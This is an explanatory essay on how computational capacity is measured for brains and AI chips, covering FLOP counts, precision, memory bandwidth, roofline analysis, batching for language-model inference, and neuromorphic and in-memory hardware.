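# Measuring the computational capacity of brains and AI hardware

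## What do FLOPS, parameter counts and memory bandwidth measure?

A machine's computational capacity is, loosely, how much computing it can do. For AI chips, people usually describe it with three figures: how many arithmetic operations the chip can do per second, how many parameters (adjustable numbers) the model running on it has, and how fast data can move between the chip's memory and processor. Since at least the 1950s, researchers have also tried to estimate such figures for the human brain, sometimes hoping to predict when computers would catch up with it.

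These measures come from computers that store data in one place and process it in another, and they suit other machines less well. Brains have no such division, and two newer kinds of hardware remove much of it: in-memory computing, which does arithmetic inside the memory, and neuromorphic chips, which engineers model on nervous systems. Even for an ordinary computer, no single number is enough. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, an investigation for the funder Open Philanthropy, treats computing power as having several dimensions, among them the number and type of operations, the amount of memory, and how fast information reaches the parts of the machine that need it.

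### Counting operations

An operation is whatever step the person counting treats as basic. The choice is partly arbitrary, since a chip carries out a single multiplication through many simpler logic steps that are not counted. In AI the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two floating-point numbers. Multiplying 1.5 by 2.25, for example, is one FLOP. Computers store floating-point numbers as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation, so that very large and very small values fit in the same space.

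FLOP/s is the number of floating-point operations a machine does each second. The common abbreviation "FLOPS" can mean either this rate or a count of operations. The chip maker NVIDIA uses it in one guide for the number of operations a matrix multiplication requires, and elsewhere for the speed of its chips.

*Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. This threshold is a total, so a developer can reach it at any speed. One of NVIDIA's current Rubin GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that does most AI work) has a peak rate of 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, and at that rate would need 79 years. A site with 40,000 of them would need about 17 hours. *Article 3* defines a floating-point operation more loosely than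 most engineers would, because it includes assignments, so merely storing a number could count.

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying an input by a weight and adding the result to a running total. This is called a multiply-accumulate, or MAC, and NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* counts it as two operations. In a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, where every output depends on every input, one pass takes about 4.2 million MACs, or 8.4 million FLOP. Anyone comparing two chips has to check whether each maker counts MACs or FLOP, because the same chip's figure is twice as high in FLOP.

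The rate on a specification sheet is a peak rate, calculated from the chip's design rather than measured on a running program. NVIDIA's older A100 chip has 108 processing units, each of which can do 1,024 MACs per clock cycle, and it runs at 1.41 billion cycles per second. Each MAC counts as two operations, so the peak rate is 108 × 1,024 × 2 × 1.41 billion, which gives the advertised 312 trillion FLOP/s. The sustained rate, which the chip reaches on a real job, is lower, sometimes much lower.

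The peak also depends on numerical precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. More bits give finer distinctions between values but need more circuitry and memory. NVIDIA gives the Rubin GPU a peak of 33 trillion FLOP/s with 64-bit numbers, 4,000 trillion with 16-bit numbers, 17,500 trillion with 8-bit numbers and 35,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers. The highest of these peaks is about a thousand times the lowest, so a FLOP/s figure means little unless the precision is stated. NVIDIA also gives a "sparse" 4-bit figure of 50,000 trillion, which applies only when some of the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip.

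### Storing and moving the numbers

A parameter is a number in a neural network that is adjusted during training. The layer above has about 4.2 million parameters, one for each connection between an input and an output. A parameter count describes the model, not the chip it runs on. The memory needed to store the parameters also depends on their precision, which is the number of bits used for each one. The language model Kimi K2.5 has 1 trillion parameters, which would take up 1 terabyte at 8 bits each and 2 terabytes at 16 bits.

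Memory capacity is the amount of data a device can hold. A Rubin GPU holds 288 gigabytes, so storing Kimi K2.5 would take at least four of them at 8 bits per parameter and seven at 16. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data per second that can move between the memory and the computing circuits. The same chip has a bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second, enough to read its whole memory once in 15 milliseconds. Latency is the delay before a result or a piece of data arrives, regardless of how much follows it. A GPU switches to other work during this delay. In an example from NVIDIA, a program has only a single thread of work for a GPU, with 16 bytes to fetch and 16,000 operations to do. With no other work to switch to, nearly all of the chip sits idle.

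Bandwidth matters so much because ordinary computers keep numbers in memory and do arithmetic in a separate processor, so every number has to travel between the two. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of what AI hardware could still take from biology, describes NVIDIA's H100, which has 34 megabytes of registers and 50 megabytes of cache right beside the arithmetic units. This memory is fast, but each bit takes six transistors, so there is little room for it. Another 80 gigabytes of slower, denser memory sit next to the processor in the same package. A model with 10 billion 8-bit parameters fills 10 gigabytes, two hundred times the size of the cache, so the chip must fetch the parameters from the slower memory again each time it goes through them. At 3.3 terabytes per second, each round takes about 3 milliseconds, however fast the chip does arithmetic. *Comparing Neural Accelerators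 & Neuromorphic Architectures* (Vineyard, Plagge and colleagues, 2021) adds that fetching data from memory takes more energy than computing with it.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that receives signals, mostly on branches called dendrites, and sends them along a fibre called the axon. When the voltage across its outer membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to its far ends, where narrow gaps separate the neuron from the cells it signals to. These junctions are called synapses. A spike arriving at a synapse can release chemicals that cross the gap and push the receiving cell's voltage up or down, making that cell more or less likely to spike. Modellers often summarise the size of this push as a single number, the synaptic weight, and liken it to a parameter. The effect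 of one spike at one synapse is called a synaptic operation.

This textbook account covers only the core of how brain cells signal. Carlsmith lists other ways, including chemicals that spread widely through the tissue and direct electrical contacts between cells. It is not settled how much these matter.

A synapse both stores its weight and applies it, whereas a stored parameter has to be fetched by a separate processor. The synapse's weight depends on how readily it releases its chemicals and how strongly the receptors on the other side respond, so the same molecules that store the weight also apply it when a spike arrives. *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2025) mentions two other values that neurons keep locally, membrane voltage and calcium concentration, both of which carry traces of what the neuron has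 recently received. Systems are co-located when the element that stores a value also computes with it or sits right beside the circuit that does. Signals still have to travel between neurons, but a brain has no single channel between memory and processor whose bandwidth anyone could look up.

### The brain in numbers

Most comparisons between brains and chips rest on four quantities, and confidence in them varies a great deal.

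The human brain is usually estimated to have 86 billion neurons. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces this figure to a 2009 study of four men's brains. Because the sample was so small, the population average could be between 73 and 99 billion. A later study used the same method on five older women's brains and found 61 to 73 billion neurons, and nobody has clearly explained the gap. Goriely reasonably concludes that the true number is unknown, but this matters little for comparing brains with chips, because the whole range lies within 30% of 86 billion and the other uncertainties are far larger.

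Synapses are harder to count because they are a few hundred nanometres across, visible only under an electron microscope, and start to decay soon after death. Carlsmith gives 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron and 10^14 to 10^15 in total. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses the same range for the whole brain and estimates that the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has 164 trillion synapses, give or take 17%. If that is right, the whole-brain total must be above 10^14, and it could be several times the neocortical figure.

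Power is the least contentious of the four. Metabolic measurements put the brain's total power use at about 20 watts, including the upkeep of its cells. Zhou and colleagues attribute more than half of this to producing spikes.

Researchers disagree about the mean firing rate, the number of spikes an average neuron produces per second. Estimates from the 1990s were often 5 to 10, and a few were as high as 100. Olin-Ammentorp uses 0.7. Estimates fell mainly because of the brain's limited energy supply. Carlsmith relies on a 2003 calculation by Lennie, who worked out how much energy a spike uses and found that the cortex has enough for only about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1.

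Zhou and colleagues reach about 1 spike per second by a shorter route. They take 10 watts for spiking, 10^11 neurons with 10^4 synapses each, and 10^-14 joules for each spike at each synapse:

10 W = rate × 10^11 × 10^4 × 10^-14 J, so the rate is about 1 per second.

The answer depends heavily on the synapse count. With 1,000 synapses per neuron, which is also within the accepted range, the same calculation gives 10 spikes per second, which restores the old estimates.

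Direct recordings tend to give higher firing rates than the energy budgets do. *MTL neurons phase-lock to human hippocampal theta* reports a median of 2.0 spikes per second across 1,854 units, recorded with electrodes in patients' brains during memory tasks. The mean is higher than the median because the rates are very unequal. In the hippocampus, a region important for memory, the median was 1.6 and the middle half of the units ranged from 0.6 to 4.7. If these rates follow a log-normal curve, as the paper reports for the full set, the hippocampal mean would be around 5. These figures may be too high, because some "units" were several cells that the electrode could not tell apart, and electrodes detect busy cells more easily than quiet ones. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* (Levenstein and Okun, 2022) describes a population with a few very active neurons and a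 surplus of nearly silent ones, so electrodes would tend to overestimate its average rate.

The energy argument looks stronger for an average over the whole brain, and 0.7 spikes per second is a reasonable working value. But most estimates of the brain's FLOP/s multiply the firing rate by the number of synapses, so a calculation deserves little trust if its conclusion would reverse at some rate between 0.1 and 10 spikes per second.

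### Four meanings of "capacity"

People use "capacity" to mean at least four things, and whether a brain or a chip has more of it depends on which meaning they use.

Computational capacity can mean the peak rate of operations. At an average of 0.7 spikes per second, the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses perform 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 synaptic operations per second. If each is equivalent to one 8-bit operation, which is a large assumption, a single Rubin GPU is 25 to 250 times faster. But this compares the chip's peak with the brain's average. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second in bursts. If they all fired 100 times a second at once, the brain would perform 10^16 to 10^17 operations per second, about half to six times the GPU's figure. Chip makers calculate peak rates in this way, by assuming that every unit is busy, but the brain's energy supply could never support such activity,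 so its peak is hypothetical in a way that the chip's is not.

Capacity can also mean the amount of information a system can store. The brain seems to store far more than any one chip. Olin-Ammentorp multiplies the number of synapses by an estimated 4.7 bits per synapse and gets 59 to 590 terabytes. That is 200 to 2,000 times the 288 gigabytes of the largest accelerator in the review.

A third meaning of capacity is the range of functions a system can compute, or the different ways it can turn inputs into outputs. The number of operations or parameters doesn't determine this range. Suppose a network has two layers in a row, and each multiplies its 1,000 inputs by a matrix to produce 1,000 outputs. The network has 2 million parameters, but a single such layer with 1 million could compute all the same functions, because two matrix multiplications in a row are equivalent to one. Replacing every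 negative number with zero between the layers greatly widens the range and adds very little arithmetic. For a whole brain, this kind of capacity is much harder to determine than the first two.

A final measure is the work a system does per second or per joule. People speak at about 200 words a minute, so a brain running on 20 watts uses 6 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp finds that language models on recent NVIDIA chips use less than that, provided the chip serves many requests together. The comparison attributes all of the brain's power to speech, though a person who is talking is also seeing, balancing and breathing.

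A comparison between brains and chips depends on how much hardware "chip" refers to, as well as on what "capacity" means. NVIDIA's 40,000-GPU site has 12 petabytes of GPU memory, 20 to 200 times Olin-Ammentorp's estimate for the brain. It draws 100 megawatts, five million times the brain's power.

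## When do these figures predict what an ordinary AI chip can do?

A GPU's peak rate and its memory bandwidth both limit how fast it can run, but on most jobs one limit is much tighter than the other. The roofline model (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2009) is a simple way to find out which.

### The roofline model

The model needs one fact about the program: its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it does for each byte it fetches from memory. If a program does I operations per byte and the memory delivers B bytes per second, the data arrive fast enough for B × I operations per second. The chip also can't exceed its peak rate, P. So:

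attainable rate = the smaller of P and B × I

*Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) gives the example of a processor with a peak of 10^12 FLOP/s and a bandwidth of 50 gigabytes per second. A program that does 2 FLOP per byte can run on it at at most 10^11 FLOP/s, a tenth of the peak. Doubling the peak would not speed this program up, but doubling the bandwidth would make it twice as fast.

The two limits are equal when the intensity is P/B, which is 20 FLOP per byte for this processor. Below this balance point, data arrive too slowly to keep the arithmetic units busy, so bandwidth predicts the speed. At higher intensities, data can arrive faster than the units can process them, so the peak rate predicts the speed. A graph of attainable rate against intensity slopes upward to the balance point and then runs flat, hence the name "roofline".

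### Generating text one token at a time

Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. An ordinary model uses all its weights for every token.

A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each has 70 gigabytes of weights. When one Rubin GPU runs the model for a single user, it has to read all of them for each token. NVIDIA lists the chip's memory bandwidth as 19.2 terabytes per second, so this takes 3.6 milliseconds. The arithmetic for each token is one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP, which takes 8 microseconds at the chip's 8-bit peak of 1.75 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Even if the chip reads and computes at the same time, it can't produce more than 274 tokens per second, and its arithmetic units are busy about 0.2% of the time. The intensity is 2 FLOP per byte, far below the chip's balance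 point of 911.

When a chip reads a prompt, all the tokens are there from the start, so it can fetch each weight once and apply it to every token. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the intensity is about 2,000 FLOP per byte, well above the balance point, and the chip does the required 1.4 × 10^14 or so FLOP in 8 milliseconds. Writing a 1,000-token answer with the same model on the same chip needs about as many FLOP but takes 3.6 seconds, 456 times as long.

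### Batching

An operator can make writing more like reading by serving many users at once, because the chip then applies each weight it fetches to the next token of every user's text. The number of texts it handles together is the batch size. With 8-bit weights, the intensity is twice the batch size, so the Rubin GPU reaches its balance point at a batch of 456. In principle, it then produces 125,000 tokens per second, and each user still gets 274.

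The table repeats the calculation for four generations of NVIDIA chips. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of eight AI chips, gives the specifications for the A100 and H100, and an NVIDIA datasheet (2026) gives those for the B200. The A100's peak is for 8-bit integers, while the other chips' peaks are for 8-bit floating-point numbers.

| Chip | 8-bit peak (trillion operations/s) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Balance point (operations per byte) | Tokens/s at batch size 1 | Batch size at balance point |
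|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 1.94 | 322 | 28 | 161 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 591 | 48 | 295 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 8.0 | 563 | 114 | 281 |
| Rubin | 17,500 | 19.2 | 911 | 274 | 456 |

From the A100 to Rubin, the peak rate grew 28-fold but bandwidth grew only tenfold. A lone user therefore gets ten times the speed, and an operator needs a much larger batch to benefit from the rest of the increase in peak rate. This trend began before these chips. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that NVIDIA's 64-bit peak rate grew 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 while bandwidth grew 17-fold, and they expect the gap to keep widening.

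The gap doesn't widen with every chip, though. The B200 has a slightly lower balance point than the H100. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, NVIDIA raised its bandwidth target for Rubin from the 13 terabytes per second it first advertised to 22, which its memory suppliers had trouble delivering. The trend also depends on the precision. NVIDIA has cut the 64-bit rate of some recent chips, so a graph of 64-bit rates would now show a narrower gap, even though AI programs rarely use 64-bit numbers.

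Batching saves energy as well as time. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token at batch size b as

E(b) = (mb + k)/b

where k is the energy needed to fetch the weights once and m is the energy that each request adds. This is the same as m + k/b, so batching shrinks only the second part. Suppose k is 50 times m. A request served alone costs 51m, a request in a batch of 10 costs 6m, and in a batch of 50 it costs 2m. Going from 50 to 500 saves less than half of what remains.

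In public measurements of 12 language models on H100 and B200 chips, energy per token drops steeply at first as the batch grows and then levels off, while the delay between tokens increases. Beyond some batch size, which differs between models, a larger batch makes users wait longer and saves almost no energy. Batching can also delay the start of the work, because the requests have to arrive first. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second needs 3.3 seconds to fill a batch of 100, which is too long for a car that has to brake. Olin-Ammentorp points out that a brain is efficient without batching.

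### What the example leaves out

The biggest omission is the attention cache. A model stores intermediate results for every token in a conversation to avoid recomputing them, and it reads them all for each new token. In their review of the field, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Patel and Singh (2026) calculate that Llama 3 70B, which is about the size of the model in the example, needs 1.3 gigabytes of cache for a conversation of 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes for one of 128,000, at 16 bits per number. Each user has a separate cache, even when users share the weights.

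After loading the weights, a Rubin GPU has room in its 288 gigabytes of memory for about 160 conversations of 4,000 tokens, so the batch of 456 doesn't fit. With the memory full, the chip has to read all of it for every step, which takes 15 milliseconds. It then produces around 10,800 tokens per second instead of 125,000, and each user gets 67 per second instead of 274. The arithmetic units run at about 9% of peak.

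More memory would not solve the problem. As the batch grows, the caches make up nearly all of what the chip reads, and the intensity levels off at about 100 FLOP per byte, a ninth of the balance point. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) finds a similar ceiling for two other models. On the two GPUs it considers, the ceiling is 5 to 22 times lower than the balance point, and only conversations shorter than about 200 tokens could reach the balance point. So for ordinary chat, bandwidth can remain the limit at every batch size.

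The size of the cache depends more on the model's design than on its parameter count. Llama 2 7B has a tenth of the parameters of Llama 3 70B, but its cache is larger, at 2.1 gigabytes for 4,000 tokens, because each part of its attention mechanism stores separate results, while parts of the newer model's mechanism share them.

The example also assumes that every token uses every weight. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, called experts. Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion parameters and uses 12.9 billion per token. This helps a lone user, because the chip reads fewer weights per token. In a batch, different tokens may use different experts, so each weight the chip fetches is used for fewer tokens.

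### How close real chips come to the limit

The roofline gives an upper limit, and real programs can fall well short of it. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four NVIDIA GPUs, with a single user in every test. On one of these models, the L4, a small chip with a bandwidth of 0.3 terabytes per second, reached 81% of the speed its bandwidth allows. The H100 has 11 times the bandwidth but reached only 27% of its limit, so it was about four times as fast as the L4.

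Part of the reason is that a GPU runs a model as a long series of small programs, called kernels, and the computer's main processor takes time to launch each one, however fast the GPU's memory is. Chen tested this by recording the series once and replaying it, which removes most of the launching. The time per token fell from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds on the H100 and hardly changed on the L4. Reading the weights should take the H100 only about 4 milliseconds, so the replay closed less than a third of the gap. That makes Chen's claim that launching causes the H100's shortfall seem too strong. The shortfall is probably smaller for a 70-billion-parameter model, because each kernel has more to read, but 274 tokens per second is still only an upper limit.

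The model can rank two chips in the wrong order. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a test with a batch of 32 and 32-bit arithmetic in which the cheaper L40S was faster than the H100, although the H100 should have been faster because it has more than twice the bandwidth. Most of the matrix multiplications were too small to split into enough pieces for all the H100's processing units. The H100 was faster in the one layer with a much larger matrix.

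### Headline rates

Advertised peaks keep rising partly because they refer to numbers with fewer and fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, the model in the example shrinks to 35 gigabytes, and a lone user could get twice as many tokens per second, but the gain depends on the software. When Chen cut the weights of a model on the L4 from 16 bits to 4, the time per token should have fallen to about a quarter of the original 62 milliseconds. It fell to 17 milliseconds with one software package, 45 with another and only 59 with a third. Coarser weights can also make a model's answers worse, which a FLOP/s figure doesn't measure.

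The number of bits does not always determine a chip's operations per second. NVIDIA lists a Rubin GPU at 17,500 trillion operations per second for 8-bit floating-point numbers and 250 trillion for 8-bit integers, a 70-fold difference. Its 64-bit rate is 33 trillion or 200 trillion, depending on whether the chip uses its 64-bit circuits or emulates them. Emulation splits one 64-bit matrix multiplication into many low-precision ones and combines the results. The 4-bit version described in *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (Mazumder, Calotoiu and Hoefler, 2026) needs 59 low-precision multiplications, yet on NVIDIA's B300, which has very little 64-bit circuitry, it runs up to 83 times faster than the native method. An emulated 64-bit rate therefore depends partly on the quality of the algorithm.

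NVIDIA often quotes sparse rates, which inflate the figures further. These rates apply to matrices containing zeros, which usually have to come in a fixed pattern of two in every four weights. On the B200, the sparse rate is twice the dense rate, which applies to ordinary matrices. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) had to derive a usable peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s per chip from a sparse figure of 360,000 trillion for a rack of 72 GPUs, dividing by 72 and then by two.

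Comparisons can mix sparse and dense arithmetic. NVIDIA projects that a system of eight Rubin GPUs will produce up to ten times as many tokens as one of eight B200s, but according to a note under its chart, the Rubin system uses sparse 4-bit arithmetic and the B200 system uses dense. On that basis, the Rubin system's peak rate is 5.6 times the B200 system's. If both use dense arithmetic, it is 3.9 times.

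A dense peak at a stated precision is a real limit that a chip can approach under ideal conditions. In tests that only multiply matrices, *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured 3,851 trillion 8-bit FLOP/s on a B200 and reports this as 96% of the theoretical peak calculated in the paper. The measurement is 86% of the 4,500 trillion FLOP/s listed in NVIDIA's datasheet.

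Clock speed is one reason why such percentages vary. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a study from NVIDIA, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) explain that the official peak assumes the chip's highest clock speed, while a working GPU keeps adjusting its speed to control its power and temperature. Chips also do extra arithmetic because they process matrices in blocks of fixed size and fill incomplete blocks with zeros. This adds 2 to 3% to the operations for large, well-shaped matrices and can add more than 50% for small ones.

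### Operations per watt

Makers of AI chips often advertise TOPS/W, trillions of operations per second for each watt. They usually calculate it from the peak rate, so it has all the problems above and some additional ones, though it seems fairer than the peak rate because a bigger chip doesn't automatically score higher.

A chip's power draw doesn't fall in proportion to the work it does. Golden and colleagues found that A100 and H100 chips draw roughly 50 to 60% of their rated maximum power while generating tokens and 20% while idle. When an H100 runs a 70-billion-parameter model for one user, it performs operations at about 0.3% of its peak rate. If it draws half its maximum power while doing so, it performs less than a hundredth of the operations per joule calculated from its specifications.

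TOPS/W figures can also leave out memory, which uses much of the energy. A designer could fill a chip with multipliers, put the memory next to it, and report an excellent figure by counting only the chip's power.

And the operations themselves may not be worth much. A chip that skips multiplications by zero can still count them as done, which raises its score on networks with many zeros. A network that needs twice as many operations for the same answer uses twice the energy on a chip with the same TOPS/W. What a user wants is answers per joule:

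answers per joule = operations per joule ÷ operations per answer

TOPS/W covers only the best case of the first term. The number of operations per answer isn't a reliable guide either. Some image-recognition networks with similar numbers of MACs differed by a factor of two in running time on a Google Pixel phone.

A useful report of a chip's performance would name the network, the task and the accuracy achieved, since a chip can look very efficient running a network too simple to be of use. It would give the measured running time, answers per second and batch size. It would also give the energy per answer, including the energy used by memory, or at least the amount of data moved to and from memory. It would include chip area and memory bandwidth, which largely determine the cost. It also helps to know whether the figures come from a real chip or a simulation, and how well the chip performs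 on other networks and when many chips work together.

There may be no single ranking of chips for buyers to use. Golden and colleagues modelled how a 70-billion-parameter language model with very long inputs would run on eight kinds of chip. At small batch sizes, the best combination of speed and energy use came from Cerebras's CS-3, a chip the size of a dinner plate that keeps the weights in its own on-chip memory. At larger batch sizes, the H100 and several other chips were among the best, and the CS-3 was not.

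### Where counting FLOP works well

FLOP counts predict performance much better for training large models. The training text already exists, so the chips can process many tokens for each weight they fetch, as they do with a prompt. Most of the work is therefore above the balance point, where the peak rate limits speed.

The number of operations needed to train a model is easy to estimate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Running the model forward takes 2, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about 4. Llama 3 70B trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

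To convert this operation count into time, engineers use model FLOP utilisation, the share of the peak rate that goes into these necessary operations. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1 on H100s. The H100's 16-bit peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s, so training Llama 3 70B at that utilisation would take 4.1 to 4.7 million GPU-hours, or between two and three weeks on 10,000 GPUs. Multiplying the GPU-hours by the hourly price of a GPU gives the cost, so engineers can estimate both time and cost before training starts.

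Utilisation is the least reliable part of the prediction. Pedersen and colleagues consider 35 to 50% healthy, but training jobs averaged about 20% in a two-week review of large clusters inside NVIDIA. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for a training run on B300 chips once it was running steadily, and 18% including the slow periods after restarts. A planner who assumed 40% and got 20% would need twice the planned time and money.

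Reported utilisation can also be wrong. One job on 288 GPUs in NVIDIA's clusters seemed to be among the best, at 54%, but counters on the chips showed 26%. The software had miscounted the operations of an unusual model design. Papers also calculate utilisation differently. The *Beam Model Technical Report* leaves out the core of the attention mechanism, which accounted for only 2% of its operations. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* includes it, which raises the count by 29% for a model with 8 billion parameters and texts of 8,192 tokens. It also divides the speed of 4-bit training by the chip's 16-bit peak, so its utilisation can exceed 100%.

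These errors mostly amount to a factor of two or three, which is small compared with the factor of 456 in the token example. They don't affect some uses of the count. Llama 3 70B, for example, falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP regardless of utilisation.

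## What do the figures mean when memory and computation share the same circuit?

The calculations so far depend on weights travelling from memory to a separate processor. Some newer chips shorten that trip, and others do the arithmetic where the weights are stored. Their makers still publish peak rates, and a few publish bandwidths, but these figures no longer give the same limits as they do for a GPU.

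### Large memories on the processor chip

The large memory beside a GPU's processor is DRAM, which stores each bit as charge on a capacitor. The fast but bulky memory on the processor itself is SRAM. Groq's chips for running language models have only SRAM. Cerebras builds its CS-3 from a whole silicon wafer, which has room for 44 gigabytes of SRAM among its cores.

In both designs, weights still move from the SRAM to nearby arithmetic units, so bandwidth means the same as it does for a GPU, though it is much higher. The table shows figures that Golden and colleagues collected for six of the eight chips in their comparison. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

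| Chip | Memory holding the weights | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Peak rate (trillion FLOP/s) | Balance point (FLOP per byte) | Time to read the whole memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | DRAM | 80 | 3.35 | 1,979 | 591 | 24 ms |
| AMD MI300 | DRAM | 192 | 5.3 | 2,614 | 493 | 36 ms |
| SambaNova SN-40 | DRAM | 64 | 2.0 | 638 | 319 | 32 ms |
| Google TPU v5e | DRAM | 16 | 0.82 | 197 | 241 | 20 ms |
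| Groq | SRAM | 0.23 | 80 | 188 | 2.4 | 0.003 ms |
| Cerebras CS-3 | SRAM | 44 | 21,000 | 125,000 | 6.0 | 0.002 ms |

Golden and colleagues don't give the precision of these peak rates. The H100's rate is for 8-bit numbers, so comparing it with another chip's 16-bit rate understates that chip's relative speed by a factor of two. This hardly matters here, because the balance points of the two SRAM chips are around a hundred times lower than those of the H100 and MI300.

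When generating text for one user with 8-bit weights, a CS-3 could keep its arithmetic units busy a third of the time and a Groq chip 85% of the time, compared with 0.3% for an H100. Batching can multiply a GPU's output by hundreds, but it could at most triple the CS-3's. That helps explain why the CS-3 lost its lead at larger batch sizes.

Memory capacity limits these chips. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights fits on one H100, but it needs two CS-3s or 305 Groq chips. Golden and colleagues give a range of 2 to 576 chips for hosting Llama 3.1 70B, and only Groq's chip has little enough memory to account for the top of that range. For the same peak rate, the CS-3 needs about as much silicon as the H100, while Groq's chips need about nine times as much, partly because Groq uses an older manufacturing process with larger transistors.

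When a language model is spread across hundreds of chips, intermediate results have to travel between them. Golden and colleagues modeled Llama 3.1 70B generating text with a very long input. Groq's chips offered one of the best combinations of speed and energy use if communication took no time, but other chips did better with realistic communication.

Even when a model fits on one device, bandwidth can be a poor guide to speed. The CS-3 has about 6,300 times the bandwidth of an H100, but when Golden and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on both, the CS-3 took 23% as long per token, so it was only about four times as fast. One reason is that Cerebras assigns different layers to different regions of the wafer, and each token has to pass through them in order. With a single user, most regions are idle at any moment. The model has 32 layers, so this could reduce speed by a factor of about 32. Much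 of the rest of the gap is probably due to delay, because signals need time to cross the wafer and each step has to wait for the one before. The roofline model leaves out such delays because they are usually small compared with the time a GPU spends reading the model's weights.

These chips are also hard to reprogram. Groq's compiler plans the chip's work in advance, and preparing a model can take more than an hour. Golden and colleagues needed about a year and a half of work with the company to get a Llama model running on nine racks (648 chips). Even then, they could run only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand.

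### Memory beside every core

Other designs divide the chip into many small cores, each holding the part of the network it computes. IBM's NorthPole, a 2023 chip for running trained networks, divides its memory among 256 cores and fetches no weights from outside the chip. Intel's Loihi 2 has a similar layout but runs networks of spiking neurons.

A Loihi core stores the current state of many neurons and the weights of the synapses leading to them. When a spike arrives, the core looks up the weights of the synapses the spike reaches and adds them to the states of the receiving neurons. If a neuron's state crosses its threshold, the core sends a new spike over a network that all the cores share. The weights never leave their core, and most of the traffic between cores is spikes.

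The layout is less brain-like than it sounds. Aimone (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Time, Space, and Energy Scaling of Neuromorphic Algorithms*, points out that the inside of a Loihi core resembles a small, specialised version of an ordinary computer, with a local memory and circuits that many neurons take turns using. Sharing circuits greatly reduces the chip area needed, but if 1,000 neurons share a core, a step can take up to 1,000 times as long as it would if each had its own circuit. The shared network also slows down when many neurons spike at once. Memory capacity is limited here too, because the memory is SRAM.

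A peak rate is harder to interpret for a spiking chip. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) lists 33.9 trillion operations per second for Loihi 2 and 26 billion synaptic operations per second for IBM's 2014 chip TrueNorth. TrueNorth has 256 million synapses, so its figure corresponds to about 100 spikes per second at every synapse. If the neurons fire once a second on average, the chip does a hundredth as many operations. Such low use may only mean that the network can do its job with few spikes, whereas on a GPU it would normally be a waste.

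The same table lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion operations per second, twice the rate in Golden and colleagues' table, evidently because the higher figure assumes sparse matrices. Comparing the H100 with Loihi 2 therefore sets a rate that depends on zeros in the weights against one for a chip that saves work when neurons are silent.

### Arithmetic inside the memory

An analog crossbar has no separate arithmetic units. It is a grid of wires with a memory cell at every crossing, and each cell stores a weight as its conductance, which is how easily it lets current through. To multiply a list of inputs by the matrix of weights, the chip applies a voltage to each row in proportion to one input. The current through a cell is its voltage times its conductance (Ohm's law), and the currents from all the cells in a column add up in the wire at the bottom. The current from column j is therefore

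I_j = G_1j V_1 + G_2j V_2 + … + G_nj V_n

where V_i is the voltage on row i and G_ij is the conductance of the cell where row i meets column j. This is a multiply-accumulate for every cell in the column, and all the columns do it at once. Conductances can't be negative, so designers usually represent a signed weight as the difference between two cells.

Since the weights stay in their cells, only the inputs and results move. Converters turn digital inputs into voltages and column currents into digital numbers. Other circuits then add the results from arrays that hold parts of the same matrix and do the steps that aren't matrix multiplications.

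The converters limit the precision of the answer. In a column of 1,000 cells with 4-bit weights and 4-bit inputs, each factor is a whole number from 0 to 15, so the sum of their products can be anything from 0 to 225,000. A converter would need 18 bits to tell every value apart. An 8-bit converter has only 256 levels, so it would round the sum to steps of about 880. Neural networks tolerate a good deal of rounding, but a chip's peak rate does not reflect it.

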